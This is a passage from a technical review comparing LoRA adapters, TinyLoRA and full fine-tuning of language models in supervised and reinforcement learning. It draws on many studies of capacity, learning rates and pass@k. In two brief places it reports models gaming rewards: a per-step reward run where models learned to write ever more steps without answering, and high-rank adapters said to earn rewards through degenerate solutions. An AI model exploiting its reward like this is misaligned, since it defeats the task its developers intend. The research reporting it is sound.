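| Code, instruction tuning | 256 | 49.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
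| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 64 | 62.4% | 64.2% | 96% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 256 | 63.4% | 64.2% | 98% |

In continued pretraining, even the largest adapter performed well below full fine-tuning, and the gap widened with more data. On code, the adapter needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match full fine-tuning on 4 billion. In instruction tuning, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, but the smaller ranks that most developers use did much worse on code. When Biderman and colleagues made the outputs more random and allowed several attempts per problem, however, full fine-tuning outperformed rank 256 until the models had 64 attempts.

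Rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning on the mathematics problems but not on the programming ones, although the mathematics dataset was larger. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because mathematics problems written in English are closer to the model's pretraining data. On Tülu-v2-mix, a general mixture of conversations and language tasks, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, mathematics and general knowledge.

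Biderman and colleagues also tested the hypothesis behind LoRA by subtracting the base weights from the fully tuned ones. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size, to count how many pieces it took to account for 90% of the variance in the difference. After 250 million tokens of code, the number was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, and it rose with further training.

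So full fine-tuning does not make low-rank changes, at least in continued pretraining on code, the only setting Biderman and colleagues analysed this way. They acknowledge that a low-rank change might still achieve the same result, and they found that adding faint random noise to a weight matrix produces a similarly high-rank change. Much of the change from full fine-tuning could therefore be noise that contributes little to the score.

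### Matching full fine-tuning until capacity runs out

*LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by the AI researcher John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, gave a more favourable account of LoRA. The experiments trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, with a separate learning-rate search for each condition. Training made one pass through either Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, or part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. The experiments compared loss, the average negative log probability of each correct token, because it is less noisy than test scores.

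High-rank adapters learned at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters matched that pace at first and then slowed, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling, but each further example helped them less than it helped the larger adapters. Thinking Machines Lab interprets the slowdown as the point where the adapter runs out of capacity. On this interpretation, limiting an adapter's capacity makes almost no difference until the data exceed that capacity, after which the developer needs more data or training to get the same result.

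This is compatible with most of what Biderman and colleagues found. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that LoRA does worse on very large datasets that resemble pretraining, and limits its claim of parity to the small and medium-sized datasets typical of later training. The main tension is over how much rank these smaller datasets need. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results, recommends rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning, the same rank Biderman and colleagues needed for code.

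O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the claim on nine Llama and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They tuned the models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks, using rank-64 adapters. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but the adapters kept a median of 98% of its improvement over the base model, measured in loss rather than task scores. The adapters had between 3.1% and 12.6% as many weights as the models.

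Raising the rank helped up to about 64 in the two Qwen3 models where O'Neill and colleagues varied it. Halving the rank from 64 to 32 raised the loss by at most 0.003 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The training examples may have favoured small updates because a language model had written them and revised each one until it passed an evaluation, so they may have contained little that was new to another language model.

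O'Neill and colleagues work at Baseten, an AI infrastructure company that had earlier found signs of the capacity limit on a clinical note-writing task (Baseten, 2025). Adapters of ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above kept up. Each example had about 1,000 output tokens, so the limit appeared at roughly 30 million output tokens.

Adapters have also done well outside language. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) compares adapters with full fine-tuning of a 300-million-weight vision model on acoustic data. Neither was clearly better, and ranks above 4 brought no benefit. Full fine-tuning scored 0.018 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, but the uncertainty was 0.060, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gap.

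### Layers, learning rates and batch sizes

Some of the disagreement over LoRA came from where researchers put the adapters. Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feedforward block, or MLP, which processes every token separately and usually holds most of the layer's weights. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and many later researchers did the same. Thinking Machines Lab compared attention-only adapters with 0.25 billion parameters against MLP-only adapters with 0.24 billion, and the MLP adapters did clearly better. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters didn't help further. Biderman and colleagues likewise found that most of the gain on code came from the MLP matrices. Two studies could therefore tune the same number of parameters and reach opposite conclusions about LoRA because they placed the adapters differently.

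Learning rates also confused comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using one rate for both would put one of them at a disadvantage. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, show how large the effect can be. They trained rank-128 adapters on mathematics with Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. With 64 examples per training step, accuracy was 6.9% at a rate of 0.000011, 20.5% at 0.00063 and zero at 0.0063.

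Failure to tune the learning rate also inflated claims for improved versions of LoRA. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on these variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate for plain LoRA and nine variants, the best scores of all ten were within about two percentage points of each other. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) likewise found that the advantage of several variants shrank as plain LoRA's learning rate approached its best value.

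The best learning rate for LoRA is not always ten times the best rate for full finetuning. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, although they tried rates only in roughly threefold steps and their runs were short. Thinking Machines Lab had already estimated a ratio of about 15 for short runs, because B starts at zero and takes time to grow. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) identifies a way to initialize and scale the adapter that makes the two best rates equal. Because the ratio varies, it is best to search for each rate separately.

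Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, tested how such a search affects the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained 400-million-weight models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, repeating most conditions with 15 random seeds. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led by two to three percentage points. On the one model where they gave both methods the same search, the two performed equally to within a margin fixed in advance. Training LoRA to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict also raised its accuracy by 4.0 points, while a meaningless sentence of equal length did not help.

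Flawed experiments have also made LoRA look better than it is. Alderete and colleagues describe a 2022 re-evaluation which found that earlier studies reporting parity with full fine-tuning had used the same data to select the best model and to report its score. With separate data and 10 to 20 seeds, LoRA trailed it by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, Thinking Machines Lab found that increasing the batch size (the number of examples averaged over before each update) hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank. The likely cause is that a product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so a developer can avoid most of this loss by using them.

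These settings explain many of the earlier contradictions, but not the gaps that Biderman and colleagues measured in continued pretraining. Because they had adapted all the layers and tuned the learning rates, the most plausible explanation is the amount and content of the data.

### Equal scores with different changes to the weights

Even when LoRA matches full fine-tuning on the target task, the two tuned models can differ on other tasks. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with tests of common sense and school science. After instruction tuning on code, the fully tuned model averaged 41.4% on these tests, and the rank-64 adapter averaged 50.9%. The rank-64 adapter had also learned less about code. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on code and still forgot less. When trained on mathematics, the rank-256 adapter forgot nearly as much as the fully tuned model.

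In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in the weights. They applied singular value decomposition to each matrix before and after tuning and compared the directions with the largest singular values. Full fine-tuning mostly kept the base model's main directions and adjusted them slightly. LoRA often added strong new directions nearly at right angles to all the old ones, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. These became rarer at very high ranks, and a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none.

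To find out whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix and tested the models again. In Llama-2-7B with a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased forgetting. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, and it suggests that part of what the adapter added harmed the model's general abilities and barely helped with the task.

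LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy. But with a high learning rate, a rank-8 adapter gained more intruder dimensions and forgot more than the fully tuned model, although its test accuracy did not suffer. Training few parameters therefore does not guarantee that the model stays close to its starting point.

The ordering also reversed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA lost its earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks did worst. Repeated merging also lets the total change exceed a rank cap set for each round. Six successive rank-8 corrections can add up to rank 48, so a hard cap would have to apply to the total change from the original base model.

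### How much information an adapter can hold

If adapters fall behind because they run out of capacity, it helps to measure that capacity directly. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measures it by training adapters to memorize sequences of 64 random tokens, drawn from a set of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so any reduction in the number of bits needed to encode a sequence must come from storing it. Tan and colleagues added sequences until the total number of bits stored stopped rising.

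On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, against 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter on the MLP matrices but 2.03 on the attention matrices. A soft prompt of similar size stored only 0.19. The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor measure of capacity unless one also knows where they act.

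In these tests, storage per parameter rose with rank, from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also finds that total capacity is finite and grows with rank, but that lower ranks can store more knowledge per parameter. The per-parameter results may differ because Tan and colleagues trained for much longer and filled each adapter to its limit.

The 40 million numbers in a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-weight model can hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, at 2 bits each. Thinking Machines Lab suggests comparing this capacity with the total loss during the first pass through the training data, which is an upper bound on the information needed to memorize the data. For language datasets, this total is typically about one bit per token. By this estimate, the 20 billion tokens of code that Biderman and colleagues used carry up to 20 billion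 bits, while their rank-256 adapter could hold about 1.3 billion, so it is unsurprising that the adapter fell behind full fine-tuning.

The estimate works less well for instruction tuning. The 73 million tokens about programming would nearly fill a rank-16 adapter, which did fall short. They should fit easily into a rank-64 adapter, which can hold about 320 million bits, but it still lost a fifth of the gain. Rank 64 lost little of the gain on the mathematics dataset, even though that dataset is larger. Counting tokens treats everything in the data as equally new, but a model learns less from each example when it has already learned most of the subject.

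In a small-scale experiment, Tan and colleagues added a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters to Qwen2.5-0.5B, which already solved 77% of three-digit additions. Supervised training on 2,000 more additions raised accuracy to about 95%, yet the adapter stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples, out of a capacity of several million bits. The model did not need to memorize the answers because it could compute them.

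Another test used training data containing random eight-digit codes, each carrying 26.4 bits that the model could not work out. The adapter stored 4.5 of those bits when a code appeared once and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. Each new code takes up more of the adapter's capacity, unlike the additions.

How much a capacity limit hurts supervised tuning therefore depends mainly on how much information the data contain that the base model neither has nor can infer. A small adapter may be enough to teach a model a new answer format for a subject it knows, even from a large dataset, but a long enough list of unfamiliar facts will exceed the capacity of an adapter of any fixed rank.

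## Reinforcement learning with very small updates

Supervised training can supply enough new information to fill an adapter, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the grader provides only a pass or a fail for each attempt. Thinking Machines Lab argued that reinforcement learning should therefore need much smaller adapters, and found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. A group at Meta later trained as few as 13 parameters and reported large gains. These results hold much better for some models than for others, and the size of the gain depends partly on how the researchers scored the untuned model.

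### One bit per attempt

GRPO belongs to a family called policy gradient methods. In the simplest of these, each attempt moves the weights by an amount proportional to

update = advantage × ∇ log p(attempt)

The second factor is the direction in weight space that makes the attempt more probable. The training program can compute it without knowing whether the attempt was any good. Only the advantage depends on the reward, so an update cannot reveal more about what the grader rewards than the advantage does. Thinking Machines Lab derives the inequality

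I(update; R | history) ≤ H(advantage)

Here R is the reward function, which has to be learned through training, and the history is everything that has happened in training so far. I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a quantity.

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information. If a quarter of the attempts pass, each result carries about 0.81 bits on average, and if none pass, the results carry no information. A finer score adds little, since a grader with 1,024 possible marks supplies at most ten bits per attempt. By comparison, a supervised example of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 bits, at the usual rate of roughly one bit per token.

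In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. The rewards supplied at most one bit per attempt, or about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters and, at two bits each, could store 6 million bits, nearly 20 times as much. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts, and the lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results too.

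The argument gives an upper limit on what training learns about the reward, but it does not show that a small adapter can learn the same thing. Someone with the base model, the training program, its random seeds and the list of 320,000 results could rerun the training exactly and recover every weight of the fully tuned model. Combined with the other three, the list is therefore a complete description of the change. But the training program computes the 8 billion new weights from that list, whereas an adapter has to contain the change itself, as a product of two thin matrices for each weight matrix. The inequality does not guarantee that a good solution of this form exists, or that training will reach it.

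Thinking Machines Lab also notes that the limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. For example, an algorithm that trains the model to predict what it will observe could learn much more from each attempt.

### Rank-1 adapters in practice

The lab tested the prediction on GSM8K and on MATH, which has harder, competition-style problems. It used the Llama-3.1-8B base model because the Qwen models' pretraining had included data that improved their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. On both datasets, rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise.

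A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a bigger and harder dataset, with attempts limited to 8,192 tokens. When each run used its best learning rate, the learning curves were almost identical for all adapter sizes and for full fine-tuning. Results were also similar on unseen problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With both methods, the models learned to write longer solutions in which they checked their work and backtracked. *Tina* likewise reports that a 1.5-billion-weight model trained with LoRA was competitive with other reasoning models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning. The best version scored 43.3% on AIME 2024.

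If the rank that reinforcement learning needs depends on how much information the adapter must store, a more informative reward should require a higher rank. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course report by Gernitis, tested this with GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The first reward depended only on the final answer, the second came from a model that scored each reasoning step, and the third measured at every token how well the model agreed with a larger one. For each reward, Gernitis trained adapters at five ranks from 1 to 256 as well as the full model, with three random seeds.

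The untuned model solved 37.5% of the test problems. With the final-answer reward, rank 1 reached 55.0% and full fine-tuning 55.3%. With the per-token reward, rank 1 reached 42.7% and full fine-tuning 42.0%. The per-step reward briefly raised accuracy to nearly 50%, but then every run, including full fine-tuning, fell to about zero as the models learned to write more and more steps without ever giving an answer. Gernitis concludes that training dynamics, not the amount of information in the reward, limit an adapter.

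These runs were too short to establish that. Each made only 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, or at most about 2.5 million tokens in total. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 1.1 million parameters and could hold about 2.2 million bits, so even a reward that provided one bit per token would barely have filled it. Rewarding only the final answer provided at most 1,600 bits, one per attempt, but still raised accuracy by more than 17 percentage points.

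Some experiments found that low ranks fell behind. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the developer kalomaze trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model to sort names alphabetically, and rank 1 came close to full fine-tuning. When the task was to reorder the shuffled steps of a procedure, ranks 1 and 4 were clearly behind ranks 16 and 64 after 100 training steps. The gaps were wider on long mathematical reasoning with a different model. But the low-rank curves were still rising, and kalomaze used the same scaling setting for every rank instead of tuning it for each one, so the small adapters may just have been learning more slowly.

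Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, trained models with at most 1.5 billion weights on a single graphics processor for 24 hours. Rank-8 adapters hardly improved them. Rank 256 helped three of the five models but caused sharp drops on a validation test in the other two, one of them already specialized for mathematics. A lack of storage cannot explain the rank-8 result, because at one bit per attempt, filling such an adapter would take roughly ten million attempts, far more than one processor can generate in a day. A cap on rank may therefore slow training without lowering final performance, and when computing time is short, slower training is hard to distinguish from a lower limit on performance.

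### Larger training runs

The largest reinforcement learning runs of 2026 probably supply far more information than these experiments, but developers disclose little about them. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that the major labs do not usually publish how many tokens an attempt takes.

If a developer used 1,000 times as many attempts as R1-Zero, the rewards would supply up to 5.3 billion bits. Storing all of them would take an adapter with about 2.7 billion parameters, or 0.27% of a model with a trillion weights. That would fit under a cap of 1% of the weights but far exceed a cap of a few thousand parameters. The rewards would still supply much less information than pretraining. The Oxford article estimates that GPT-4 trained on about ten trillion tokens, which at one bit each is nearly 2,000 times as many bits.

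The true requirement could be much lower, because many attempts provide the same information. It could also be higher if the developer uses denser feedback. With a per-token reward and attempts of 10,000 tokens, even R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could supply 53 billion bits. Longer tasks have the opposite effect, since an agent that works for hours and is judged once, at the end, still gets only one bit. The rank-1 experiments do not show how training on several kinds of task affects the requirement, because each covered only one kind. A model that has to improve at programming, web research and mathematics in the same run may need several different changes.

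### TinyLoRA

A rank-1 adapter still has millions of parameters, because its size depends on the width of the model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed this dependence with a method called TinyLoRA. It builds on an earlier method, LoRA-XS, which applies singular value decomposition to each weight matrix W and keeps only the r largest pieces. These give two thin matrices of directions, U and V, and a small diagonal matrix Σ with the sizes of the pieces. LoRA-XS freezes all three and trains only a matrix R with r rows and r columns:

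W' = W + UΣRVᵀ

Multiplying an input by Vᵀ gives its components along the r directions that W amplifies most. R mixes these components, Σ rescales them, and U maps the result onto W's r strongest output directions. The adapter can therefore change how these input and output directions are connected, but it cannot add new directions. The main experiments used r = 2, so R has four entries.

TinyLoRA replaces even those four entries with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

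W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed random r × r matrix. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ. With u = 1, a single number sets how far W moves in one random direction.

Several weight matrices can share the same trained numbers, which reduces the total further. A model with n layers and m adapted matrices in each then has n × m × u / t trained numbers, where t is how many matrices share each set of u numbers. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 such matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers. Training one number per matrix gives 196 trained numbers, and sharing each number among about 15 matrices gives 13. Sharing among all 196 gives a single number that adjusts the whole network. These counts are accurate for a hard cap because the base model determines U, Σ and V, and a random seed determines every P before training starts.

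Morris and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, using GRPO with four attempts per problem and three passes through the data. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates, averaged the results over three random seeds, and reported the result for the best rate.

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
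| 0 (untuned) | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training a single number added about four points. According to the paper, training 120 numbers recovered 95% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, which implies that the fully fine-tuned model scored about 96%. By that estimate, training 13 numbers recovered about three quarters of the improvement.

In 16-bit precision, 13 numbers take up 208 bits. With a limit of one bit per attempt, the 90,000 attempts in the training run could have supplied up to 90,000 bits of reward information, over 400 times as much. The limit is therefore very loose here, and most of the gain needed only a tiny fraction of that information.

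Supervised training did worse at both sizes and needed at least a million parameters to work well. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because an example solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so training has to reproduce the wording and layout along with the reasoning, and a tiny update can't store all of it. In reinforcement learning, features that don't affect the reward appear in passing and failing attempts alike, so their effects tend to cancel out.

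The two methods also used solutions from different sources, since only reinforcement learning trained on the model's own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently on text the model had produced. A fairer test would train the model on correct solutions it had generated, using the ordinary supervised loss. Supervised training still helped at this size, as tuning 13 numbers added seven points.

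### Retained gain on harder tests

Morris and colleagues then trained the models on 8,523 harder problems and tested them on GSM8K and five harder test sets. The scores below are averages over the six tests. The last two columns compare them with full fine-tuning, which averaged 48.0 for the 3-billion-weight model, 55.2 for the 7-billion-weight instruct model and 59.5 for the mathematics model.

| Model | Trained numbers | Average score | Share of full-tuning score | Retained gain |
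|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 32.7 | 68% | 0% |
| | 16 | 37.1 | 77% | 29% |
| | 252 | 45.0 | 94% | 80% |
| | 129,024 | 46.9 | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 40.3 | 73% | 0% |
| | 13 | 50.1 | 91% | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2 | 96% | 87% |
| | 392 | 54.4 | 99% | 95% |
| | 100,352 | 54.6 | 99% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 37.2 | 63% | 0% |
| | 196 | 43.7 | 73% | 29% |
| | 392 | 52.8 | 89% | 70% |
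| | 6,272 | 52.9 | 89% | 70% |
| | 100,352 | 55.0 | 92% | 80% |

For the 7-billion-weight instruct model, training only 13 numbers gives 91% of the full-tuning score but only 66% of the gain. Training 196 numbers gives 87% of the gain. Full fine-tuning improved the mathematics model more, by 22.3 points compared with 14.9 for the instruct model, but small updates captured a smaller share of that improvement. Training 196 numbers gave 29% of the gain, and training 100,352 still left the model 4.5 points short of full fine-tuning.

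The shortfall is largest on AIME 2024, where the mathematics model scored 13.3% before tuning, 20% with 196 trained numbers and 40% with full fine-tuning. But the test has only 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 4, 6 and 12 correct answers. The results are also erratic, as the model solved eight problems with 392 trained numbers but only five with 6,272. Leaving AIME out of the average raises the largest adapter's retained gain from 80% to 84%, so AIME explains only part of the gap.

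A more serious problem is that Morris and colleagues took the untuned and fully tuned scores from an earlier paper on reinforcement learning, SimpleRL-Zoo, instead of measuring them themselves. They followed most of that paper's settings in their own training, but any difference between the two groups' training or grading still affects the retained gain.

Such differences can be large on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 76% in the first experiment and at 88.2% in the second. From the higher starting point, full fine-tuning adds only 3.5 points and training 13 parameters adds 3.6. The small update therefore retains 103% of the gain from full fine-tuning, compared with about 75% in the first experiment.

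The method of generating answers can produce a gap of this size. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested the base Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction training, in *How Low Can You Go*. The model solved 64.9% of GSM8K problems when it sampled each token at random from its predicted probabilities, and 88.0% when it always took the most probable token. Training four parameters with GRPO raised the first score by 6.9 points and lowered the second by 1.3. On this test, the update seems to have made random sampling less harmful without helping the model solve problems it had got wrong when always taking the most probable token.

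The measurements by Kulkarni and colleagues also raise a doubt about the table. On three tests, the untuned scores that Morris and colleagues list for the instruct model nearly match those that Kulkarni and colleagues found for the plain model. The scores are 88.2 and 88.0 on GSM8K, 64.6 and 64.0 on a set of 500 MATH problems, and 30.0 for both on AMC, another competition. SimpleRL-Zoo studied plain models, so the row may describe a different model from the one that Morris and colleagues tuned. If so, some of the gain credited to tuning 13 numbers came from the developer's instruction training.

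When Kulkarni and colleagues tuned the instruct model itself, it had little left to gain. Training up to four numbers changed its sampled scores on GSM8K and MATH by at most 1.2 points, and even LoRA added only 2.9 on MATH. The 66% and 87% in the table are calculated correctly from the published scores, but they may overestimate what a cap retains. The results for the mathematics model support a more cautious estimate.

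### Other model families

Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained numbers, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 74% on GSM8K, while a Llama model of similar size reached 60%. A larger Llama model reached 85% with 500 numbers but hardly improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems. If so, the tiny updates may not have taught Qwen anything new.

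In October 2026, Kulkarni and colleagues carried out the broadest replication. They trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with eight random seeds for each of the smallest adapter sizes. Their version of TinyLoRA shares one set of u numbers across every matrix in the network, so it trains u parameters in total. They compared it with LoRA adapters up to rank 32 (81 million parameters on Qwen2.5-7B).

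On that model, training four parameters raised the sampled MATH score by 6.9 points, training 256 raised it by 16.9, and rank-32 LoRA raised it by 28.5. With LoRA as the baseline instead of full fine-tuning, the two smaller updates retained 24% and 59% of the gain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they retained 28% and 71%.

In the other families, training up to four numbers changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points on either GSM8K or MATH. Llama and Mistral had room to improve, since rank-32 LoRA added 18.9 and 19.4 points on GSM8K when the models always chose the most probable token. Under the same conditions, training four numbers added 1.4 and 0.2 points, or about 7% and 1% of those gains. The DeepSeek-7B result is less informative because LoRA itself improved that model by only about two points.

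The likelier explanation for the failure is that the few random directions available to the adapter did not include a useful one. Poor training could also explain it, because Kulkarni and colleagues set the learning rate with a formula and did not search for the best one. But when they tried out parameter values directly, without GRPO, they found little more improvement on these three models. The failure does not conflict with the finding that rank 1 is enough for Llama-3.1-8B, because a rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters and learns its own directions. For Llama and Mistral, the number of trainable parameters needed for most of the gain is between a handful and a few million.

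Results also depend more on the random seed at this scale. Each seed gives the adapter different directions, so the gain can differ by several points from run to run. On Qwen2.5-7B, on average, training two numbers added 2.2 points on MATH, while training one added 4.8. A developer who needed reliable results under such a cap would have to try several seeds and keep the best, which lengthens the search and lets the developer choose among more possible changes than the parameter count suggests.

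### Training that collapses at higher rank

Raising an adapter's rank sometimes hurts in reinforcement learning, although it never should if training works properly, because a higher-rank adapter can represent everything a lower-rank one can. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems, with one pass through the data and eight attempts per problem.

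| Adapter rank | Trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
| 8 | 22 million | 78.1% |
| 32 | 87 million | 77.3% |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3% with the same random seed and averaged 73.2% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Variation between seeds could therefore explain the differences among the low ranks, but not the collapse. Larger batches made the collapse worse. With 128 attempts per update instead of 64, rank 64 also collapsed, scoring 8.7% with one seed and 8.6% with another. Rank 256 still scored only 6.6% with 16 attempts per problem.

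Thinking Machines Lab had trained the same base model at rank 128 without a collapse. Gernitis also saw no collapse when training a smaller model at rank 256 with the final-answer reward, and Morris and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they enlarged LoRA-XS adapters. Kazakov and Javat attribute the disagreement to a combination of training settings. They used the same learning rate for every rank and acknowledge that tuning it separately could move the point of collapse. Their setup was also unusually fragile, since every method failed with a constant learning rate, which had worked for Thinking Machines Lab.

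The cause of the collapse remains uncertain. An earlier abstract of *Structure Over Scale* said that high-rank adapters earned rewards through degenerate solutions that bypassed reasoning. The later version makes the weaker claim that the collapsed adapters used only a few of their available directions, and it finds that this measure alone does not predict which runs fail. The trained change at rank 256 spanned the equivalent of about 18 directions, compared with 14 for the working adapter at rank 64.

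A low cap does not prevent such failures either. A few of Kulkarni and colleagues' TinyLoRA runs diverged under the standard GRPO loss. In one, with only 16 trained numbers, GSM8K accuracy fell from 82% to 40%. They traced the problem to rounding errors that occasionally gave a single token an enormous influence on the update. Because every matrix shared the same numbers, one bad step changed the whole network. Ordinary LoRA runs were not affected, and limiting each token's loss fixed the problem.

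Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics. Kazakov and Javat ran one on logic puzzles, where a rank-8 adapter scored 11.8% and full fine-tuning scored 19.1%. They do not give the untuned score, but the adapter achieved at most 62% of the gain from full fine-tuning, which would be its share if the untuned score was zero. QuanTA, an adapter that multiplies several small arrays to produce a high-rank change, scored 20.6%. It used 35 million parameters, compared with 22 million for the rank-8 adapter. The experiment used a single seed, so the ranking may differ with other seeds, but the result suggests that the form of a small update can matter more than a modest difference in its size.

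## Whether small updates teach new skills or bring out existing ones

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up as much space as 26 characters of plain text, which is far too little to hold a method for solving mathematics problems. The usual explanation for how such small updates can work is that the base model already has the skill, and tuning only makes the model use it more often. If so, capping the size of the update should reduce the gains only slightly on tasks the base model can already do some of the time, and more on tasks it cannot do at all.

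Zhou and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a language model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Their main evidence was a 65-billion-weight model that became a good chat assistant after supervised training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They limited the data but not the number of trained weights. Conversational style is also fairly easy to bring out, so reasoning is a harder test of the hypothesis.

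### Telling selection from teaching

If tuning selects an existing skill, the base model should already solve the same problems occasionally. If tuning teaches a new one, the tuned model should solve problems that the base model fails however often it tries. Researchers check this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems. Here is an invented example with two problems:

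| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance of success per attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Problem B, chance of success per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Tuning made the model more than seven times as likely to succeed on the first attempt, but it can now solve only one of the two problems. To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of the n would include at least one of them:

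pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs do not include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

No number of failures proves that a model lacks a skill. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate that 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 1.2% per attempt, at 95% confidence. A model can also answer correctly without having the skill, by guessing the right number after faulty reasoning.

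### Base models with many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, before and after reinforcement learning. The tuned models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested it at several stages of training.

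| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

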